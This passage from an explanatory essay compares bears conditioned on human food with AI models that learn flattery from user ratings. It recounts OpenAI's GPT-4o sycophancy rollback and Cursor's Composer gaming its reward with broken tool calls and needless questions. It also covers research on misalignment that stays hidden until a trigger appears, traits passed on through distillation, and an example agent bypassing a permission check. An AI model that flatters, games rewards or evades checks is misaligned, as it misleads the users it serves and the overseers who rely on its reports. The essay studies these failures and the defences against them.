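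If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings have a weight of 0.2, honesty scores 0.4 points higher than flattery. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery scores 0.2 points higher. Training then favours flattery, even though the primary signal still favours honesty and has more weight than ratings. In this example, the switch happens when ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. A developer could pass that threshold with a change that seems modest, especially if several changes shift the balance at once.

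OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the model's shift towards sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. OpenAI's account does not compare the model with the same model trained without the ratings, which would have measured how much they contributed. The case is therefore good evidence that a product trained partly on ratings became sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings alone would have made it so.

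OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations showed nothing alarming, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of evidence used in training, so it offered little protection against a flaw in that evidence. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a test that counts thumbs-ups will favour the flattering model, just as training did.

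OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model before release, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

Over the weekend OpenAI monitored how people were using the model and what they thought of it. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions added to each ChatGPT conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT‑4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

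Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to its testers' judgement, and planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance.

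The new rules about testers' judgement address the decision that went wrong in April, but they depend on staff noticing a problem and managers being willing to delay a model that users like. The sycophancy tests are easier to apply consistently, but experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can pass such tests and still manipulate users in situations the tests do not cover.

OpenAI also planned to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if it means asking people about a reply after they have seen the consequences, as Liang and colleagues did in their simulated shop. Measuring whether people keep using ChatGPT would help less, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them.

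Another plan was to let users choose from several default personalities and adjust the model's behaviour through feedback as they talk to it. That would stop one group's tastes from determining the model's tone for everyone. But a user who enjoys flattery could then get more of it, as could happen with a model trained separately on each person's ratings.

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users. OpenAI's rollback is a partial counterexample, since the company acted within four days of starting the release. But that update's flattery was unusually blatant, and a company has less reason to withdraw a model whose flattery is mild enough for people to enjoy without noticing.

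### How Cursor trained on coders' reactions

Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 why Cursor went beyond simulated tasks and trained Composer on programmers' implicit signals. The computer on which a coding model runs its commands is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives it instructions and checks its work is much harder. Any errors in simulating that person carry over into training, and using real users removes that source of error.

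Still, real users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large amount of data. Training on reactions to older versions of the model also makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, which is another reason Cursor uses a five-hour cycle.

In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent slightly fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but replies also arrived 10.3% faster. Users may have complained less because they waited less, so the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is not clear evidence of better code. The rise in edits kept is harder to explain by speed. Cursor gives no margin of error for any of these results.

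Composer's broken tool requests show how training can teach a model to avoid bad scores. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an honest attempt would often lead to a negative reward, so training would make such attempts less likely. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken requests, so those requests never led to a negative reward. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, lowering the probability of honest attempts left more for broken requests.

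Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits had a different cause. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. This habit is harder to correct than a broken command because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward never stopped favouring more questions, so without a change the model would have edited less and less. Cursor saw the rate of editing fall in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

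A coder who gets a needless question from Composer loses a minute or so and may not think of it as a fault. But when Composer does this across all its users, it is a tool that avoids difficult work.

### When users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more chances to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that the cheating is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, with no outside check on it. Real users have work to do and will object if it goes badly. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, a model that earns more of it must be better, so each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw that the company can fix.

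The conclusion follows from the premise, but reward hacking puts the premise in doubt. Neither of Cursor's examples clearly shows users exposing a hack. Engineers caught the needless questions by tracking how often Composer made edits. Users' reactions were already part of the reward, but they had not stopped the questions. The case does show that a company can find and repair such flaws when it tracks the right figures.

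The GPT‑4o update supports the argument better. Within days, wide use revealed problems that the evaluations and the A/B test had missed. But by then the update had reached ChatGPT's general users, and the early reactions had been misleading.

*Who's in Charge?* allows a more direct test because it separates harm that users noticed from harm that they did not. In some conversations, users had acted against their own values by sending messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. In others, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude supported, and some had acted on them by filing documents, ending relationships or moving home. Most still held the beliefs, and these conversations got more thumbs-ups than average.

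Ratings therefore flagged harm only when users recognised it, and otherwise rewarded it. The method explains part of this contrast, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. They could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. But the high ratings for false beliefs, which are the more worrying result, do not depend on looking for regret.

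Users can also report bugs that do not exist. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer may frustrate a developer who does not understand it, much as the users in the *WildReward* data complained about correct refusals. The people with the most to complain about may also stop using the product. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15 and does not prove that frustration drove them away. If frustration did drive them away, their complaints would disappear from the data while their problems remained.

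Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that users can see soon and have a reason to act on. Users usually react to a Composer edit within an hour, which is long enough to find out that a program will not run but often too short to discover a security flaw or that the code will be hard to change next year. A programmer may keep an edit with one of these less visible problems, and it will then count as a success in the reward signal.

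Cursor expects the delay to grow as models take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Cursor would then receive fewer reactions, but each would be to a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should make some shallow fixes easier to spot. But a user may rate a chatbot's advice about a marriage or a job long before learning how it turned out. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users could not change a rating after sending it.

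## Which wildlife measures have counterparts for AI

Wildlife managers can act on the food, the people who supply it or the animal. The corresponding targets for AI developers are the reward signal, the users whose reactions feed into it and the model. The table pairs each wildlife measure with the closest measure available to developers.

| Measure | What it does to animals | Nearest AI counterpart | How close | Evidence |
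|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing food | Takes the reward away | Keep ratings out of the reward signal, limit their weight, or use them only to find faults | Close, and much easier to carry out | Durango's containers; Meta's assistant lost more helpfulness when heart reactions counted for more |
| Better natural food | Gives animals a reason to feed elsewhere | A stronger reward for replies that are correct and hold up later | Fairly close | Aspen's good crop years; the simulated shop |
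| Education | Asks people not to supply food | Advice to users on how to rate | Close, but probably weak | Signs and visits failed in Aspen; people often mistake flattery for honesty |
| Fines and notices | Make supplying food costly | Ignore or discount suspect ratings | Partial | A small comparison in Aspen; experiments with one user's votes |
| Aversive conditioning | Makes the behaviour unpleasant | Prompt negative examples and further safety training | Partial | Sequoia's bears; further training reduces bad behaviour in models but can leave some hidden |
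| Tagging and collars | Show what one animal does over time | The same behaviour tests on every version, and readable memory | Close | GPS studies of bears; OpenAI's added sycophancy tests |
| Translocation | Moves the animal away from the food | None | No match | Most of the evidence on bears is against it |
| Killing | Stops one animal for good | Rollback, retraining, deleting memories or retiring a model | Partial, because a developer can reverse it | Bears in British Columbia; GPT‑4o |

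### Cutting off the supply of ratings

In Durango, keeping garbage from bears depended on hundreds of households latching their bins every week, and many didn't latch them. An AI developer, by contrast, can stop training on all users' ratings with a single decision.

But that decision does not undo flattery the model has already learned, whereas Durango's bears gradually came to avoid the treated streets. Other sources of flattery remain, since paid raters can prefer agreeable replies too.

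A developer that wants to keep some of the information in ratings can limit their weight. In Meta's experiment, the assistant lost less helpfulness when heart reactions had a lower weight. But a weight that looks safe on average may not be safe for every group of users. In the worked example, gameable users approve of flattery 60 points more than honesty, while ordinary users approve of it 10 points less. Suppose that the developer adds a second signal, which scores honesty 20 points above flattery for everyone, and that ratings make up a share *w* of the total weight. If the model can recognise gameable users, training pushes it to flatter them when:

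60 × *w* > 20 × (1 − *w*)

This happens once *w* is above 25%. But when 2% of users are gameable, honesty is still rated 8.6 points higher on average, so the developer would see the two signals agree at any weight. A safe limit therefore depends on the users who are easiest to please rather than on the average.

The strictest option that still uses ratings is to treat them only as pointers to faults, never as rewards. Staff read the conversation behind a thumbs-down, work out what went wrong, and write a test or a better example. Because users complain only about harm they notice, staff would also need to read some of the praised conversations.

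Even if the developer never trains on ratings, rewards can still affect a model's behaviour through an agent's memory of what customers rated highly, or through training by the customers themselves. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, changed the behaviour of GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 using the training service OpenAI offers its customers. A business could use a service like this to train a model on its own customers' clicks. The developer has even less control over open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them.

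### Rewarding something better than approval

Aspen's bears went back to wild land when the berry and acorn crops were good. The AI counterpart to this wild food is a reward for replies that are correct and still look good later, like the delayed ratings that made the shopping chatbots more honest.

A bear with enough acorns may never come into town, but a model rewarded for correctness can still be rewarded for approval, because training adds the rewards together. As in the calculation above, the reward for correctness therefore has to outweigh the reward for approval, and this must hold for each kind of user that the model can recognise.

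On some subjects, developers have little to reward except user approval, much as bears at Lake Tahoe had little wild food to return to. Developers can test whether a program runs, but they can't easily check whether someone was right to end a friendship. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering replies to this kind of question. For such conversations, leaving approval out of the reward may be safer than trying to outweigh it with other rewards.

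### Advising and screening raters

A company could put a note beside the thumbs-up button asking users to judge whether a reply is accurate, not whether they like it. The Aspen trials give little reason to expect this to help much, since signs and door-to-door visits did not change how people stored garbage. Flattery can also be harder to recognize than an open dumpster. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as objective or honest, so users trying to reward honesty may still reward flattery.

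Developers can't fine users for bad ratings, but they can ignore those ratings. This is only a partial counterpart to a fine, because it doesn't change what users do. But it works without their cooperation, which is an advantage over every measure Aspen tried.

One simple method is to give each person who rates the same total influence, however often they click. In the worked example, gameable users rate 10% of their conversations and ordinary users rate 1%, so gameable users supply 17% of the ratings despite being 2% of users. Suppose everyone has 100 conversations. Nearly all gameable users and about 63% of ordinary users will then rate at least once. If each of these people counts equally, the gameable users' share of the influence is:

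2% ÷ (2% + 98% × 0.63) ≈ 3%

That is well below the 14% threshold for flattering everyone, and the developer does not need to know which users are gameable. But the method does not prevent targeted flattery.

Limiting each person's influence should also help against sabotage. Hillel and colleagues found that ordinary ratings did little to dilute an attacker's ratings, but a limit per person would force an attacker to create many accounts. The limit would not help when thousands of sincere users each reward the same kind of flattery once.

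A developer could go further and exclude users who seem easy to manipulate, as Carroll suggested might be possible. But this would discard their complaints along with their praise. If a chatbot were harming people who are lonely or dependent on it, the developer would lose the ratings most likely to show it. The developer could avoid this by leaving these users' praise out of the reward but still using their complaints to find faults.

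### Training a behaviour away

In Sequoia, aversive conditioning worked best soon after a bear got human food. An AI developer can likewise respond to an unwanted behaviour by giving the model examples of it with low scores, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool requests, or by training the model on better replies. The developer has an easier job than park staff, who must find the bear first and may get only a few chances a week. It is hard to know whether the training removed the behaviour or only stopped it in the situations the developer tests.

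Further training can reduce sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth, the agents worked on a model with about 2 billion weights.

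Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the results so far, wrote a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on several tests. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor. They also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Almost all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on honest answers it had written itself.

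In two runs for which Chen and colleagues report sycophancy figures, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Test scores could also be misleading. When the researchers accepted only unusual methods, the best one for sycophancy did at least as well on the tests but worse with the auditor.

In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Because fixing one behaviour can worsen another, the agent worked on all ten behaviours together and rejected any change that made one significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A developer may therefore need little data to correct behaviour that it can measure.

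As far as the experiments show, these models did not learn their sycophancy from users' ratings, so the results are only indirect evidence about undoing what users have rewarded. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which matters for a product like Composer that is updated every few hours.

### When training hides a behaviour

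Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model picks up a broad tendency to misbehave from narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

The team trained GPT‑4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Afterwards the model gave almost no bad answers to eight standard test questions. When the team told it to answer the same questions inside a template that looked like computer code, 0.41% of its answers were bad, which the team put at ten times the rate without the template. GPT‑4o without any of this training gave no bad answers. The later training had removed most of the misbehaviour, but some remained in settings like the one where the model had learned it.

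Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start hid far more of the bad behaviour. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT‑4o looked safe on the standard questions but gave bad answers 22% of the time with the code template. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave bad answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

The trigger can be ordinary. In another experiment, the team trained GPT‑4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

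This may help explain why the safety data that Williams and colleagues mixed into training improved a therapy chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the harm. In both studies, the good examples taught the model to behave well in most settings but did not change its behaviour in the setting the bad examples covered.

The bad examples in most of these experiments came from other sources, whereas users rate the model's own replies, and this difference may matter. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT‑4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer falsely. The instruction was meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. When the researchers later gave the same instruction with unrelated questions, the model misbehaved in 11.6% of its replies if it had trained on its own false answers, and in 21.6%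 if it had trained on another model's. A similar comparison with Qwen3-32B, an open model, found no clear benefit from training on the model's own answers. Behaviour learned from ratings may therefore be less likely to stay hidden until a particular prompt triggers it, but developers could not rely on that.

Animal learning offers a close parallel called renewal, in which an extinguished behaviour returns when the setting changes. Developers should therefore test a corrected model in the setting where it learned the behaviour. If users rewarded flattery in long conversations about their relationships, with a memory profile in the prompt, testing the model with short factual questions will not show whether the flattery has gone.

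### Following a system over time

Collars and tags let researchers see that the same Aspen bear used the town one year and wild land the next. A developer can follow a model more closely by saving every version and giving each one the same tests.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of the risks of systems that keep changing, set out how to make the comparison. In words, it is:

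change in risk = new version's rate of harmful behaviour − old version's rate, measured by the same judge on the same tasks

If the judge changes along with the model, either could have caused a change in the score. The developer can check which by having the new judge rescore the old versions. The developer should also compare each version with a much earlier one, because increases too small to detect in one update can add up over fifty updates.

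Gong and colleagues also propose a way to measure the effect of choosing between candidate updates. Suppose a company has two candidates, one that acts harmfully in 10% of tests and another that does so in 30%. The average is 20%, so a company that picks the second adds 10 percentage points of risk by that choice alone. The measure applies directly to companies that release whichever candidate gets the most thumbs-ups. They would need to keep and test the candidates they rejected to find out whether their choices favour flattery.

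Most AI systems store memory as text, so a developer or user can read what the system has kept about a person or a past task, whereas a collar cannot reveal what an animal remembers. But a short note often leaves out how it came about. An agent might store "offer a refund" without recording that this was based on one customer's rating. Gong and colleagues describe a system called MemTX that records where each memory came from and what depends on it.

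### Why translocation has no counterpart

Wildlife managers translocate a bear to separate it from the food it has learned to seek. A developer does not need an equivalent, because it can cut off the reward without moving the model.

The closest AI counterpart to translocating a bear is offering a model to different users. When OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. But ChatGPT and the API had already been using the same weights, so OpenAI only closed one way of reaching them. A translocated bear also has to find food in unfamiliar country and may walk home. Nothing in this case resembles either, so the similarity is too slight to guide decisions.

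### Four kinds of removal

Killing a bear eliminates everything it has learned and might still do. A developer can remove a model's behaviour in several ways, which differ in what remains afterwards.

| Action | What it undoes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | What the weights learned after the checkpoint | Stored memories, and anything learned before the checkpoint | Useful learning since then |
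| Retraining with a better reward | Behaviour that the developer can measure | Behaviour in settings that nobody tests | Time, computing power and the risk of new faults |
| Deleting memories | The notes that carry the behaviour | Skills, summaries or models made from those notes | Useful knowledge about the user or task |
| Retiring a model | Access to that model | Successors that learned from it | The loss to people who rely on it |

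Rollback is the fastest measure. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT‑4o update in about a day. Rollback suits a fault that appears suddenly in one large update, but is less suitable for a system that learns continually. If a company updates a model every five hours and takes a week to notice a problem, going back a week discards about 34 rounds of learning, most of which may have been useful. If the company then restarts training with the same reward, the model will probably learn the behaviour again.

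Rolling back a model's weights leaves its memory unchanged, and deleting a memory may not remove its effects. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that uses an unsafe workaround to get past a permission check. The agent saves the workaround as a reusable skill, the skill becomes part of later workflows, and a new model trains on records of those workflows. Deleting the original memory leaves the skill, the workflows and the new model in place. Deleting everything that came from it may also destroy useful skills, so the developer needs records of what came from each memory.

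They propose an experiment that could show whether a repair has worked. Researchers save a copy of the agent, give it a misleading experience and let it keep learning. They then remove the source of that experience and test whether the effects persist. After a repair or rollback, they let the agent learn again to see whether the behaviour returns. For the refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied, this test could show whether deleting the one highly rated refund would restore the agent's earlier behaviour or whether the lesson had already spread to later notes.

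Deletion is not the only option, since the fuller summaries that Bensal and colleagues tried reduced sycophancy without it.

### What successors can inherit

AI companies often train a new model (the student) on text that an older one (the teacher) wrote, a process called distillation. If a company rolls back a flattering model after training another on its replies, the flattery may survive in the student. There is evidence that filtering out the flattering replies before training can fail to prevent this.

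Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that broke a strict number format, then trained a student model on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, though it had never seen the word in this training. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed through written reasoning about mathematics problems, even when they kept only correct and harmless examples.

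The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. GPT‑4.1 and GPT‑4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from one checkpoint. This suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model rather than hidden information that any model could learn from. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts with the same weights as its teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output will either move the student towards the teacher or leave it where it is.

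In 2026 *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. It recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and training data come from, as well as behaviour. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits like a favourite animal are simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

Later work questions how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that learns a small adjustment to add to the model's original weights, which stay fixed. In one test, the original model named a wolf in 8.9% of replies about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student named a wolf in 1% of replies with a very small adjustment, 50%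 with a medium one and 10% with the largest. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

A company that trains all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk of this kind. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT‑4o using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works. Nief and colleagues' finding also applies only to hidden signals. A student model trained on openly flattering replies can still learn flattery from them.

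When the effect does occur, it can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers written by the model before it. The share of replies that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 replies.

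When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the models' internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. The researchers then added a tenth-generation student's shift to the untrained base model, also without a system prompt, and the base model mentioned owls in 19% of replies. The student still had the preference, but a behavioural test without the system prompt would not have detected it.

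The three family lines are not typical. The researchers chose two of them because their teachers' output mostly passed the filter. The study also used LoRA and a harmless trait. It shows that a clean behaviour test cannot prove that a trait has gone, but it does not show that flattery lasts for ten generations.

Bear cubs of food-conditioned mothers mostly kept to wild food if they grew up away from human food. A model, by contrast, may pick up an unwanted behaviour even from training data that contains no examples of it, if the data come from a closely related teacher model with that behaviour.

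The simplest defence is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, a training method that applies a varying penalty when the student moves too far from its starting point. It reduced unwanted traits substantially while keeping much of the useful learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect hidden traits. Researchers train copies of a student on several sets of data from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait changes the weights in nearly the same way every time, while different tasks change them in different ways, so the shared part of the changes can reveal the trait.

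### Protests when a model retires

The public can also resist removal. Most households in the first Christina Lake survey opposed killing the bears, and OpenAI faced much more organised opposition when it retired GPT‑4o.

The model OpenAI retired was GPT‑4o, not the flattering update of April 2025, which it had withdrawn within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT‑5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted GPT‑4o, because users of the free version had not got it back. Business customers could use it in their own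 customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

A petition to keep GPT-4o had almost 21,000 signatures soon after the model's removal, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). Campaigners had already called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Small (2026) described the users' grief and several wrongful death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, and noted that critics called the model dangerously sycophantic.

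Affection for the model was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT‑4o, such as companionship, and 13% described a practical dependence on it, for instance in their work. Others objected to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed nearly 10% of posts in a larger collection as being about users' rights and how companies govern AI. People who post for a campaign are not typical ChatGPT users, so these figures describe only the protest.

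GPT‑4o's defenders were losing something they used every day, whereas most of the households around Christina Lake did not depend on the bears, and those who opposed killing them mainly objected to harming the animals. Some of GPT‑4o's defenders had also supplied the ratings and other feedback that shaped the model, so they are more like the resident who fed the bears than the neighbours.

Killing a bear is irreversible, but OpenAI could restore GPT‑4o after withdrawing it and did so once, which gave campaigners a reason to continue. In October 2026 they were still asking for its return, though some now wanted OpenAI to publish the weights so that others could run the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one such proposal from October 7. At the time, OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest API version of GPT‑4o on October 23.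 If OpenAI published the weights, it would be practically impossible to enforce the model's removal, since anyone could keep a copy and train it further.

The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT‑4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which got friendlier personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, and can kindly tell someone they are wrong. But OpenAI retired GPT‑4o partly because it pleased people too much, so when it adjusts newer models to satisfy the people who miss GPT‑4o, it has to check that the flattery doesn't return.

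Users complained when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT‑5.6 in November 2026, as they had over GPT‑4o, and some called its replacement inferior, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Some resistance seems likely whenever a company removes a model that people have built into their work or lives, whether or not it flatters them.
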